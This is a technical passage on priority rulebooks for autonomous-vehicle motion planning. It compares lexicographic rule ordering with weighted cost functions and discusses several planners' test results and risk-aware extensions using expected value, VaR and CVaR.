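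Suppose $x$ is lexicographically better than $y$, and $k$ is the first rule on which they differ. Then $y$ is worse than $x$ by at least $\delta_k$ on that rule. On each lower rule, $x$ may be worse than $y$, but by no more than $M_i$. Therefore

$$C(y) - C(x) \geq w_k \delta_k - \sum_{i>k} w_i M_i$$

The right-hand side is positive, and the cost ranks $x$ ahead of $y$, if

$$w_k > \frac{1}{\delta_k} \sum_{i>k} w_i M_i$$

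An engineer can set the lowest weight to 1 and work upwards. If trajectories with the extreme scores are available, a smaller weight produces a tie or a reversal, so the bound cannot be lowered in general.

For example, suppose collision is a yes-or-no rule, clearance is scored as a shortfall of up to 100 cm in steps of 10 cm, and delay is scored in seconds, up to 120. Delay has weight 1. Clearance needs a weight above $120/10 = 12$, say 13, and collision needs a weight above $13 \times 100 + 120 = 1{,}420$. If the engineer measures clearance to the millimetre, its weight has to exceed 1,200. With a clearance weight of 1,201, the collision weight has to exceed 120,220.

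For yes-or-no rules, the bound gives the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time as in ScenicRules' error value. If every rule has the same number of levels, the weights work like place values in a number with one digit per rule. Double-precision arithmetic represents whole numbers exactly up to about $9 \times 10^{15}$, so a rulebook of 15 rules, the size nuTonomy reported for its production code, could have at most 11 levels per rule.

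### When a fixed weight reverses a priority

Suppose a planner gives the higher-priority of two rules a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 1. Trajectory $p$ scores (0.005, 0) and trajectory $q$ scores (0, 0.8). Their weighted costs are 0.5 and 0.8, so the planner picks $p$. Under the rulebook, $q$ is better because it has the lower score on the higher-priority rule.

By the bound, a weight of 100 guarantees the correct order against a score of 0.8 on the lower rule only if different scores on the higher rule differ by more than 0.008. A weight of 1,000 would order this pair correctly, since $p$ would then have a cost of 5. But a trajectory scoring (0.0005, 0) would have a cost of 0.5 and again rank ahead of $q$. With continuous scores, every finite weight leaves some pair in the wrong order.

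This difference does not always change what the car does, because a planner needs only the best available trajectory, not a correct ranking of all of them. For any finite list of candidates, a large enough weight on the higher rule gives the right choice. With a continuous range, a fixed weight is enough if each unit of violation on the higher rule never saves more than a known amount on the lower one. Choosing $p$ over $q$ saves 0.8 on the lower rule for a violation of 0.005 on the higher one, a rate of 160, so any weight above 160 gets this choice right. However, an engineer who sets the weights in advance does not know the highest rate the car will encounter.

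The reversal is not always a mistake. If the higher-priority score is a clearance shortfall in metres and the lower-priority score is a delay in minutes, $p$ passes 5 mm too close but saves 48 seconds. Many people would prefer $p$, so a rulebook that ranks $q$ first needs a justification.

### What a single cost makes easier

Faster computation is the main practical argument for a single cost function. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a hierarchy of $N$ rules can require solving $2^N$ optimization problems in the worst case, one for each combination of rules to satisfy. A planner with a smooth reward can instead solve a single problem by following gradients.

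Solving rule by rule avoids most of those combinations, but Penlington and colleagues call this method myopic because each stage ignores the rules below it. If a stage settles on a solution that is only locally best, later stages cannot undo the choice. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a truck-technology subsidiary of Daimler Truck, add in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) that solving several times per control cycle takes longer and makes it harder to reuse the previous plan as a starting point.

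A cost function can also express graded trade-offs, such as accepting 5 mm of clearance for 48 seconds, which a strict priority forbids. Engineers can fit its weights to recorded driving with established methods. On Motional's crowd dataset, a weighted model agreed with people about as often as a rulebook did. However, nobody can read the priorities off the weights. Veer and colleagues, Penlington and colleagues, and the group at Torc have each tried to keep the priorities visible while optimizing a single function.

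### A reward that follows the ranking

Veer and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, rank trajectories by which rules they satisfy. With three rules there are eight ranks. A trajectory that satisfies all three comes first, followed by those that satisfy rules 1 and 2, rules 1 and 3, only rule 1, rules 2 and 3, only rule 2, only rule 3, and none. Each rule has a robustness $\rho_i$, a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it does not. The reward, which the planner maximizes, is

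$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\, \text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{1}{N}\rho_i \right)$$

The step function is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a violated one. The constant $a$ must be greater than 2, and every $\rho_i$ must lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

With three rules and $a = 2.01$, the value the planner uses, satisfying rules 1, 2 and 3 adds 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 to the reward, respectively. A trajectory that satisfies only rule 1 gets 8.12 from these step terms, and one that satisfies only rules 2 and 3 gets 6.05. The reward also includes the average robustness, which can shift the comparison by at most 2.01. That is less than the difference of 2.07, so the trajectory that satisfies rule 1 always has the higher reward.

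The general proof has the same two parts. Let $k$ be the first rule that the better trajectory satisfies and the other does not. The worse trajectory may satisfy every rule below $k$. If there are $m$ of these, they add up to

$$a + a^2 + \dots + a^m = a \cdot \frac{a^m - 1}{a - 1} < a^{m+1} - a$$

because $a - 1$ is greater than 1. Rule $k$ adds $a^{m+1}$. It alone is therefore worth more than all the lower rules together, by a margin greater than $a$, while the averages differ by at most $a$. This is the weight bound for yes-or-no scores, with room left for a tie-breaker.

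The reward corresponds to a rulebook with $N$ yes-or-no rules in a total order and, at the bottom, one rule that averages all the robustness values. The severity of a violation counts only in that last rule. Suppose one trajectory hits a car gently after crossing a solid line, and another hits it at full speed without leaving the lane. Both violate the collision rule, so the solid-line rule determines the ranking, and the full-speed crash gets the higher reward. A rulebook that scores collisions by impact energy, as the 2019 paper recommends, ranks the gentle collision as better.

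Step functions have no useful gradient, so the planner replaces each one with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The guarantee then fails near the point where a rule changes from violated to satisfied. For example, with two rules, $a = 2.01$, and the steepness of 30 that Veer and colleagues use for an illustration, a trajectory with robustness (0.01, −1) barely satisfies rule 1, badly violates rule 2, and gets a reward of about 1.83. A trajectory with robustness (−0.01, 1) barely violates rule 1, comfortably satisfies rule 2, and gets about 4.22. The smooth reward reverses the priority of the rules, much as a fixed weight did for $p$ and $q$.

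The planner first scores 7,776 sequences of acceleration and steering, which takes under 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor, and then improves the best one with ten gradient steps. In one simulated scene, the planner's car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary car in its lane, so it moved into the next lane. When another vehicle occupied that lane, the planner's car used the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it did, because the minimum-speed rule ranked below both rules about lane lines. It passed a double-parked vehicle without leaving its lane.

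Planning took an average of 0.091 to 0.094 seconds in the four road scenes and about 0.105 seconds in the two intersection scenes, and at most 0.133 seconds. The researchers used the same settings throughout. The planner was given the other vehicles' future motion, and each scene ran only once for the timings. The tests therefore show that the planner applied the priorities correctly in six staged situations, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in traffic. The researchers also did not compare it with a hand-tuned cost function.

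### Weights that separate while the solver runs

Penlington and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, include Emilio Frazzoli, a co-author of the 2019 paper. Their cost is a weighted sum whose weights change during the optimization:

$$F(x, k) = \sum_i g_i(k)\, r_i(x), \qquad \frac{g_{i+1}(k)}{g_i(k)} \to 0$$

Here $k$ is the number of weight updates, and a lower index means a higher priority. As $k$ grows, each rule's weight becomes negligible next to the weight of the rule above it. For any two trajectories, there is a value of $k$ beyond which $F$ ranks them as the rulebook does. For $p$ and $q$, this happens once the weight of the higher-priority rule is more than 160 times that of the lower-priority rule. By Debreu's result, no single $k$ is in general large enough for all pairs.

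Starting with a very large $k$ would bring back the weakness of solving rule by rule, because the steep upper rule would dominate the others. The method therefore starts with similar weights and increases the differences between them between solver steps. In a test problem with two variables, the upper rule, $(x_2^2 - 1)^2$, is zero on the lines $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, and the lower rule is the squared distance from (1, 2). The best solution is (1, 1), where the lower rule scores 1. A solver that handles the upper rule first and starts near $x_2 = -1$ moves to that line and has to stay there, so the best it can reach is (1, −1), where the lower rule scores 9. If both rules influence the early steps, the solver can cross to the better line.

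Whether it does depends on how quickly the weights separate. The researchers ran three schedules from 10,000 random starting points:

| Ratio of upper to lower weight after $k$ updates | Runs that reached the best solution |
|---|---|
| $1.1^k$ | 2.5% |
| $1 + 0.1k$ | 73.5% |
| $(k+1)^{1/4}$ | 100% |

With the fastest schedule, the lower rule loses its influence before it has moved the solution far. Penlington and colleagues derive a condition on the schedule that prevents some of these failures, but meeting it does not guarantee success. They prove convergence only for the top rule, showing that the solutions approach points where small changes no longer improve that rule. The rule-by-rule method has the same guarantee.

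For driving, the ratio between neighbouring weights was $(k+1)^{1/8}$ and the solver took 480 steps for each plan, so the final ratio is only about 2.2, and the highest of the five rules weighs about 22 times as much as the lowest. A cost with those weights still ranks $p$ ahead of $q$ by a wide margin. Reaching a ratio of 160 would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ steps. The theorem about the limit therefore gives little information about the plans a car would follow, and the support for the method comes from its test results.

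The tests used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. A rule-by-rule planner with the same number of solver steps provided the comparison. One set had 150 ordinary scenes. The other had 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam, while the lane to the left is free. The table gives the average violations:

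| Rule, highest priority first | Ordinary: descent | Ordinary: rule by rule | Cut-in: descent | Cut-in: rule by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and clearance | 0.00059 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.000056 |
| Correct carriageway | 0.00003 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Arrival on time | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Lane keeping | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

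The two methods tied in 117 of the 150 ordinary scenes. A few scenes account for the rest of the difference, including two in which the rule-by-rule planner left the road and stopped. In the cut-in scene, lexicographic descent changed lanes in 14 of the 15 variants, and its result was better under the rulebook in 13. The rule-by-rule planner stayed behind the jam in all 15.

Yet the rule-by-rule planner has the better cut-in average on the top rule, so a lexicographic comparison of the two columns would favour it. At least three quarters of the descent method's total on that rule must come from the two variants it lost. In one it exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds, and in the other the cutting-in vehicle forced it onto the shoulder. Penlington and colleagues conclude from these cases that the solver needs careful tuning. A count of wins doesn't reflect how bad the losses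 are, and for a car, two bad outcomes in 15 may matter more than 13 better ones.

### Torc's four tiers

The controller at Torc, called W-SQP, makes a more modest claim. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe it as "a priority bias, not lexicographic priority preservation". It sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers, which are safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Every constraint may give way by an amount called a slack, and the cost includes

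$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \rho_j \sum_k \left(s_k^{(j)}\right)^2$$

where $s_k^{(j)}$ is the slack of tier $j$ at time step $k$. The weights $\rho_j$ are $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1. Limits on acceleration, steering and speed stay absolute, but collision avoidance and the road edge are constraints that can give way.

Squaring the slack makes the penalty for small violations close to zero. If a total violation of 1 unit is unavoidable and the controller can divide it between the top two tiers, the division that minimizes the cost function puts about 0.001 in the safety tier and 0.999 in the regulatory tier, whereas strict priority would put nothing in the safety tier. The controller also tries to keep the centres of two vehicles 3 m apart and measures the shortfall in squared metres. In one time step, letting the distance fall to 2.983 m adds as much to the cost function as exceeding the speed limit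 by 3.2 m/s.

A penalty proportional to the slack would avoid this, because above a certain finite weight the solution satisfies the constraints exactly whenever that is possible. Hajieghrary and colleagues penalized the squared slack instead because it made the solver markedly more robust, and they leave the proportional version to future work.

The constraints in a tier also share one slack per time step, which keeps the problem small enough to solve ten times a second. The regulatory tier contains both the speed limit and a limit on the distance from the planned route. If the car strays 1 m beyond the permitted distance, the shared slack is already 1, and the car can exceed the speed limit by 1 m/s without increasing it. The researchers acknowledge that the units within a tier are not balanced. The controller records each constraint's violation separately in every cycle so that an engineer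 can see which constraints were violated.

They tested the controller on 150 scenes from the Waymo dataset, chosen for their complexity, with simulated vehicles that react to the car. The scenes required 28,131 solves on a workstation. A second run limited each solve to 90 ms of processor time:

| Solve time | No limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28.4 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Mean | 77.6 ms | 39.6 ms |
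| 99th percentile | 1.08 s | 96 ms |
| Longest | 5.74 s | 104 ms |

With the limit, 11.9% of solves stopped early and returned the best plan so far. Some of those plans were physically impossible because they put the next position up to 15.5 m from where the car could be. The controller therefore uses only the planned acceleration and steering, and computes the next position from its model of the vehicle. Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that the controller is guaranteed to run in real time, which would require a deadline enforced by the hardware platform and tests on a car's own computer.

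To measure driving quality, they compared the controller with the recorded human drivers on 25 rules. Two of the rules score only how closely a drive follows the human's path, so they reported those separately. On the 16 rules about safety and traffic regulation, the controller complied 0.04 percentage points less often than the human on average. Individual rules differed much more. Level 10 is the highest priority, and compliance is the percentage of all time steps without a violation:

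| Rule | Level | Human | W-SQP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike-lane encroachment | 10 | 99.04 | 98.08 | −0.96 |
| Non-traversable surface | 9 | 99.98 | 97.12 | −2.85 |
| Drivable surface | 7 | 100.00 | 97.94 | −2.06 |
| Speed limit | 3 | 99.50 | 97.25 | −2.25 |
| Following distance | 3 | 85.93 | 88.53 | +2.59 |
| Jerk | 1 | 96.31 | 92.57 | −3.74 |

In the near-zero average, a gain on following distance offsets a loss on leaving the road, a rule six levels higher. Under a rulebook, that gain could not make up for the loss. Hajieghrary and colleagues caution against reading the average as parity on every rule. They trace the three largest safety and regulatory losses to scenes where the car strayed furthest from the human's path, and those losses disappear in the half of the scenes with the least straying.

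The tiers do have an effect. With all four weights set to $10^4$, the average loss on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising all four to $10^8$ increased it to 1.03, so larger penalties without an order did not help. This is good evidence that separated weights steer violations towards less important rules. But the approach is still far from a priority that an engineer can state and rely on, because the amount of steering depends on the units, the scene and the solver.

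### Whether the lower rules ever count

One objection to strict priority is that two trajectories almost never have exactly the same continuous score, so the highest continuous rule on which they differ decides nearly every comparison and the rules below it have almost no effect. For example, if the top rule rewarded distance from pedestrians without limit, a car would take a detour of any length to stay a millimetre farther away, and rules about comfort or travel time would never affect its choice.

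Designers can avoid this by writing rules that score zero up to a threshold. The clearance rule in the 2019 overtaking experiment, $\max(0, C_0 - l_x)$, does this. With $C_0$ at 1 m, gaps of 1 m, 1.4 m and 3 m all score zero, so lane keeping and path length decide between them. The lane-change rule near an intersection also gives zero to every change made early enough. Wongpiromsarn uses thresholds for risk rules, to prevent over-optimization of the higher-priority rules. Thresholds also work with gradient methods. Penlington and colleagues square the excess over the limit, so the score changes smoothly at the threshold.

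Such ties appear to be common, since both planners satisfied all five rules in most of the ordinary driving scenes. The researchers had selected scenes in which the recorded driver satisfied the top three rules, so that share would be lower in harder traffic. In Torc's more complex scenes, the collision constraint was relaxed in 2.5% of time steps.

A threshold also removes some of the disagreement between a rulebook and a weighted cost. If the higher rule ignores the first 0.01 of violation, $p$ scores (0, 0) and beats $q$ under both. But a trajectory that scored (0.015, 0) before the threshold now scores (0.005, 0), and the two methods disagree again. Thresholds restore ties only among trajectories that satisfy the higher rule. If every available trajectory violates it, as when the lane is too narrow for full clearance, the smallest difference on that rule again decides the ranking.

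### Thresholds and tolerances

It may seem simpler to ignore small differences wherever they occur, but this can make the ranking circular, as in the earlier example of an engineer who ignored clearance differences of less than 8 cm. A threshold avoids the problem. Consider three trajectories, A with scores (0, 2), B with (0.4, 1) and C with (0.8, 0). Under a tolerance of 0.5, scores on the higher rule that differ by less than 0.5 count as tied, and the lower rule decides:

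| Pair | Difference on the higher rule | Deciding rule | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | lower | B |
| B and C | 0.4 | lower | C |
| A and C | 0.8 | higher | A |

The three results form a cycle. A planner that goes through a list and keeps the better of each pair would return C for the order A, B, C. It would return A for the order B, C, A, and B for the order C, A, B. The car's behaviour would depend on the order in which its software generated the candidates.

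With a threshold of 0.5 on the higher rule, the scores become (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0). A and B tie on the higher rule, and B is better on the lower one. C is worse than both on the higher rule, so the ranking is B, A, C regardless of the order in which the trajectories are listed. Like rounding, a threshold changes each trajectory's score before any comparison, so the result is still an ordinary rule and no cycle can occur.

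A tolerance cannot create a cycle when only two planners are compared. Penlington and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001 per rule to decide which of their two planners did better in each scene. If a benchmark ranked three planners this way, a single scene could produce a cycle like the one among A, B and C.

However, a threshold creates an abrupt change. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 on the higher rule become 0 and 0.01, and that small difference outweighs any loss on the lower rule. Rounding scores into steps would restore ties above the threshold, but it would create an abrupt change at every step. An engineer who wants to trade off two rules gradually has to give them equal rank and merge them, which puts a small cost function with explicit weights inside the rulebook.

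## 2026: comparing trajectories before the outcome is known

The 2019 comparison requires the complete outcome, which a planner on the road doesn't know because it depends on what other people will do. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn extended the rulebook to rank trajectories when the planner has only probabilities for their actions.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

The extension starts from a set of scenarios $\Omega$, each with a probability. A scenario $\omega$ describes the people around the car, for example how attentive or aggressive they are. A function $\mathbf{E}(\tau, \omega)$ gives everyone else's motion if the car drives trajectory $\tau$ in that scenario. Their motion can therefore depend on the car's, as when a pedestrian steps out because a slowing car seems to be giving way.

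In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and a group of pedestrians is walking on the sidewalk 25 m ahead. The car can hold its speed, brake gently at 1 m/s², brake hard at 4.5 m/s², or hold its speed and move 1 m out of its lane. Four scenarios determine whether someone enters the road:

| Scenario | Probability | Hold speed | Brake gently | Brake hard | Move over |
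|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever steps out | 0.980 | no | no | no | no |
| Someone steps out whatever the car does | 0.001 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone steps out if the car slows at all | 0.009 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Someone steps out if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.010 | no | no | yes | no |

Four rules score the manoeuvres. They come from the rulebook in Motional's crowd study.

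| Rule | Hold speed | Brake gently | Brake hard | Move over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision: squared impact speed, if someone steps out | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: metres out of the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic flow: speed limit minus lowest speed | 0 | 1.77 | 15 | 0 |
| Comfort: squared excess over comfortable braking | 0 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |

Braking gently from 15 m/s at 1 m/s² over 25 m lowers the squared speed to $15^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 25 = 175$, so the car would hit the pedestrian at 13.2 m/s. Hard braking stops the car after exactly 25 m, and moving over leaves enough room to miss anyone who steps out. In the rulebook, avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort, and neither of those two has priority over the other.

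The planner has to choose a trajectory before the scenario is known, so the 2019 comparison is not enough. Under that comparison, holding speed ranks first in three of the four scenarios, which have a total probability of 0.999, and braking hard ranks first in the other.

### Four measures of risk

Each trajectory now has several possible scores on a rule, with a probability for each. A risk measure reduces them to one number. For a score $f$ that varies with the scenario, Wongpiromsarn discusses four measures:

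- The expected value is the average score weighted by probability, $\sum_\omega Pr(\omega)\, f(\omega)$.
- The worst case is the largest score that has any chance of occurring.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the score stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$, or $\min\{d : Pr(f \leq d) \geq \alpha\}$.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average score in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes, or $\inf_\beta \{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(f-\beta, 0)]\}$.

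Braking hard and moving over have no collision risk in this example. The measures disagree about the other two manoeuvres:

| Measure of collision risk | Hold speed | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.999 | 0 | 175 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 4.5 | 35 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 225 | 175 |

Compared with holding speed, gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because pedestrians who take slowing down as an invitation to cross also step out. Its expected harm is $0.010 \times 175 = 1.75$, against $0.001 \times 225 = 0.225$ for holding speed. If the model assumed that pedestrians ignored the car, gentle braking would have an expected harm of $0.001 \times 175 = 0.175$ and rank ahead of holding speed.

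At a level of 0.95, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. For gentle braking, these are the 1% with a collision and another 4% without one, so the average is $175/5 = 35$. A common shorter definition of CVaR, the expected score given that the score exceeds VaR, gives 175 because it leaves out that 4%. The two definitions agree only when the distribution is smooth enough.

VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its level are. At 0.99 it gives gentle braking a risk of 0, and would do so even if the impact speed were twice as high. It can also rate a whole as riskier than the sum of its parts. Suppose a route has two stretches, each with an independent 0.6% chance of a collision that scores 100. VaR at 0.99 is 0 for each stretch but 100 for the whole route, because the chance of at least one collision is about 1.2%.

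Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should use only risk measures that satisfy a set of axioms, and they discuss pitfalls of the common ones. Wongpiromsarn requires only one axiom, monotonicity, meaning that if one score is never higher than another, its risk must not be higher either. All four measures, including VaR, satisfy it.

### Rules with a measure and a threshold

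Each rule $r$ gets its own risk measure $\rho_r$ and its own threshold $\gamma_r$, the largest risk that counts as acceptable. The risk-aware rule scores a trajectory by the excess:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(r_\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the score of $\tau$ on the original rule. All trajectories within the threshold tie, so lower-priority rules can decide between them.

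The new rules keep the priorities of the old ones. Each assigns every trajectory a single non-negative number, which is all the 2019 definition requires of a rule. They therefore form an ordinary rulebook that ranks the car's trajectories instead of complete outcomes. The 2019 theorems apply to it without further proof, so its ranking is a preorder and cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences.

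Existing search algorithms for rulebooks also apply, but only when scores add up along a path. Expected values do, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but VaR and CVaR generally do not. Wongpiromsarn expects the formalism to be most useful where several planners each propose a few trajectories and the car has to pick one.

### Each manoeuvre best in turn

With thresholds of zero for traffic flow and comfort, each of the four manoeuvres comes out best under some setting of the other two rules:

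| Collision measure | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Collision excess (hold, gentle, hard, over) | Best manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0, 175, 0, 0 | Hold speed |
| Worst case | 175 | 0 | 50, 0, 0, 0 | Brake gently |
| Expected value | 0 | 0 | 0.225, 1.75, 0, 0 | Brake hard |
| Expected value | 0 | 1 | 0.225, 1.75, 0, 0 | Move over |

VaR at 0.999 with a threshold of zero caps the probability of a collision at 0.1%. Holding speed meets the cap exactly and breaks no other rule, so it ranks first. If the erratic pedestrian were slightly more likely, holding speed would exceed the cap.

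Gentle braking is the hardest to justify. Under the worst-case measure, it is optimal only if the collision threshold is at least 175 and below 225. Below 175, hard braking has the lower collision score, and from 225 upwards, holding speed is also acceptable and doesn't slow traffic. A designer who picks a threshold in this range accepts hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h. Wongpiromsarn also mentions CVaR at levels above about 0.9987 as a way to make gentle braking optimal, but this also requires a collision threshold of at least 175. Under expected value, gentle braking is never optimal, because holding speed meets every threshold that gentle braking meets.

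With an expected-value measure and a threshold of zero, only hard braking and moving over are acceptable under the collision rule. The choice between them then depends on the lane-keeping threshold. If it is below 1 m, moving over breaks a rule that ranks above traffic flow and comfort, so hard braking is the better choice. If it is 1 m or more, moving over breaks no rule.

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could take a regulator's rulebook, written for judging finished drives, and add a measure and threshold to each rule. Under the original rulebook, braking hard is better than moving over in all four scenarios because the car stays in its lane. The 1 m threshold reverses that preference, so the risk-aware version is not a refinement of the original in the 2019 sense. A regulator who wants to preserve its preferences therefore has to limit the thresholds as well.

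### Safe trajectories and the reasons for a choice

Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory safe if its excess is zero on every rule. Excess can't be negative, so any other trajectory is worse than a safe one on at least one rule and better on none. If a safe trajectory exists, the optimal trajectories are therefore exactly the safe ones.

This use of "safe" differs from the everyday one because the rules also cover traffic flow and comfort. In the first row of the table, holding speed is safe, although it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian at 54 km/h. In the third row, hard braking cannot hit anyone but is not safe, because it is uncomfortable and holds up traffic. Safe trajectories also tie, so the ranking does not favor the one least likely to cause a collision.

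Another result is meant to help explain the car's choices. If $\tau^*$ is optimal and another trajectory $\tau'$ has a lower excess on some rule, then with positive probability $\tau'$ does worse than $\tau^*$ on a rule that is not lower in priority. Otherwise, by monotonicity, $\tau'$ could have a higher risk only on rules below the one where it is better. Its advantage on that rule would outweigh those losses, so $\tau'$ would be strictly better than $\tau^*$, which is impossible.

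For example, when gentle braking is optimal, someone might object that holding speed is better for traffic flow. The result guarantees a reply, here based on the collision rule: if a pedestrian steps out whichever action the car takes, holding speed leads to a harder impact. But that scenario has a probability of 0.001, and in another scenario, nine times as likely, gentle braking causes a collision that holding speed would have avoided. The result guarantees that there is a reason for the choice, but not that the reason is good, so judging the choice also requires the risk values and thresholds.

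Wongpiromsarn proves a similar result for a trajectory that does better in a single scenario. The result requires that lowering a score in any scenario with positive probability also lowers the risk. Expected value has this property, but the other three measures don't. VaR at 0.99, for instance, stays at zero if a collision with a probability of 0.1% becomes milder.

### Who sets the thresholds and where the probabilities come from

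The formalism takes the thresholds as given. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the constraints on a car's planner to quantitative risk acceptance criteria, with separate criteria for different levels of injury. Someone still has to set those criteria, but a public authority can debate an acceptable rate of serious injuries more easily than it can debate a CVaR level for squared impact speed.

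Their simulated case weighs a collision with a jaywalking pedestrian against a rear-end collision with the vehicle behind. Wongpiromsarn's example has no vehicle behind, so braking hard would only cause delay and discomfort. It also has no oncoming traffic, although it was inspired by an accident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. If the example included both vehicles, braking hard and moving over would each risk a collision, so no manoeuvre would fully satisfy the top rule.

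The probabilities matter as much as the thresholds. Gentle braking would have the lower expected harm if the chance that mild slowing leads a pedestrian to step out were below about 0.03% instead of 0.9%. Engineers would need recordings of a great many encounters with pedestrians to tell those two figures apart with confidence, and the chance may differ between a school street and a business district.

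*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It treats the CVaR that a planner computes from predicted motion as an estimate, not a guarantee about the actual clearance. It then applies conformal calibration, which uses observed outcomes to correct for prediction and sampling errors.

### Searching when risk has no formula

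The pedestrian example has four candidates, but many planners choose from a continuous range. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (September 2026) presents an algorithm for this case, where each candidate is a policy described by a list of $d$ numbers, such as the control points of a path. The algorithm has no formula for a policy's risk and can only query it, for instance by running simulations. It works on rules in a total order, which a designer can reach by refining the rulebook.

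The method assumes that each risk is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$, which means that the risks of two policies a distance $D$ apart differ by at most $L \times D$. One query can then bound the risk of a whole region. In a box whose longest side is $l$, every policy lies within $\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,l$ of the centre $c$, so for any policy $\pi$ in the box

$$q(c) - L\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,l \ \leq\ q(\pi)\ \leq\ q(c) + L\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,l$$

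where $q$ is the risk. The algorithm handles the rules in order of priority and, for each rule, does the following:

1. Cover all the remaining policies with boxes, and keep a list of specific policies already found.
2. Compute two bounds on the lowest achievable excess. The best policy on the list gives an upper bound, and the lowest excess that any box could contain gives a lower bound. The difference is the certified gap.
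3. Discard every box whose lowest possible excess is above the upper bound.
4. Halve the widest remaining box along its longest side, query the two new centres, and update the bounds. Once a policy on the list meets the threshold, halve only boxes that might contain policies on both sides of it.
5. When the time for this rule runs out, or no box needs halving, keep the policies whose excess is no higher than the upper bound and move on to the next rule.

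On each rule, the returned policy's excess is at most the gap above the lowest excess achievable among policies that passed the earlier rules. This guarantee holds whenever the search stops. Wongpiromsarn also proves that the gap shrinks to zero with unlimited computation, if the boxes fill the policy space exactly and the search samples good enough policies. Until then, strict priority holds only up to the gap, so if the search stops with a gap of 0.1 on the collision rule, the final policy may be up to 0.1 worse on collisions than the best one.

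### A test with a known answer

The synthetic benchmark has one rule and policies $(x, y)$ with both numbers between −1 and 1. The risk is

$$q(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)^2 + (y - x^2)^2$$

which is zero only at (0.5, 0.25). Its slope never exceeds about 10.31, and Wongpiromsarn sets $L$ to 11.

The search starts with the whole square as one box. The risk at its centre is 0.125, but the margin of error is about 15.6, so the algorithm can't rule anything out yet. Once the boxes have sides of 0.25, the margin is about 1.94. The box in the corner near (−1, −1) has a risk of 3.64 at its centre, so no policy in it can have a risk below 1.69. The policy (0, 0) has a risk of 0.125, so the algorithm discards that box.

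Wongpiromsarn compared the algorithm with a uniform 30 × 30 grid and with best-first search, which always splits the box that looks most promising. Each method ran for 900 iterations, with thresholds of 0 and 0.05. Standard best-first search left a large gap, but with bounds that account for the threshold, its gap matched the new algorithm's. The new algorithm still ruled out more of the policy space, which helps when lower-priority rules are used to choose among the remaining policies. The grid found policies of similar quality with half as many queries but gives no guarantee about them. The benchmark has only one rule, so it does not test how the algorithm handles priorities.

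### Merging onto a highway

The second test is a simulated merge. The car has five seconds to move into the next lane between two vehicles, one 45 m ahead and the other 35 m behind. All three start at about 15 m/s. Eight numbers describe the car's path. The driver behind has a 45% chance of reacting promptly, 25% of reacting late, 20% of reacting weakly and 10% of not reacting at all. The driver in front is less responsive. The program draws 200 scenarios in advance and reuses them for every path, so each path has a fixed risk.

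The search starts from a smooth path that ignores the other vehicles. The table shows the excess of that path and of the final one:

| Rule, highest priority first | Risk measure | Threshold | Starting excess | Final excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with another vehicle | average of worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the vehicle behind | average of worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
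| Shortfall from a three-second headway | average of worst 10% | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort from acceleration and curvature | none needed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

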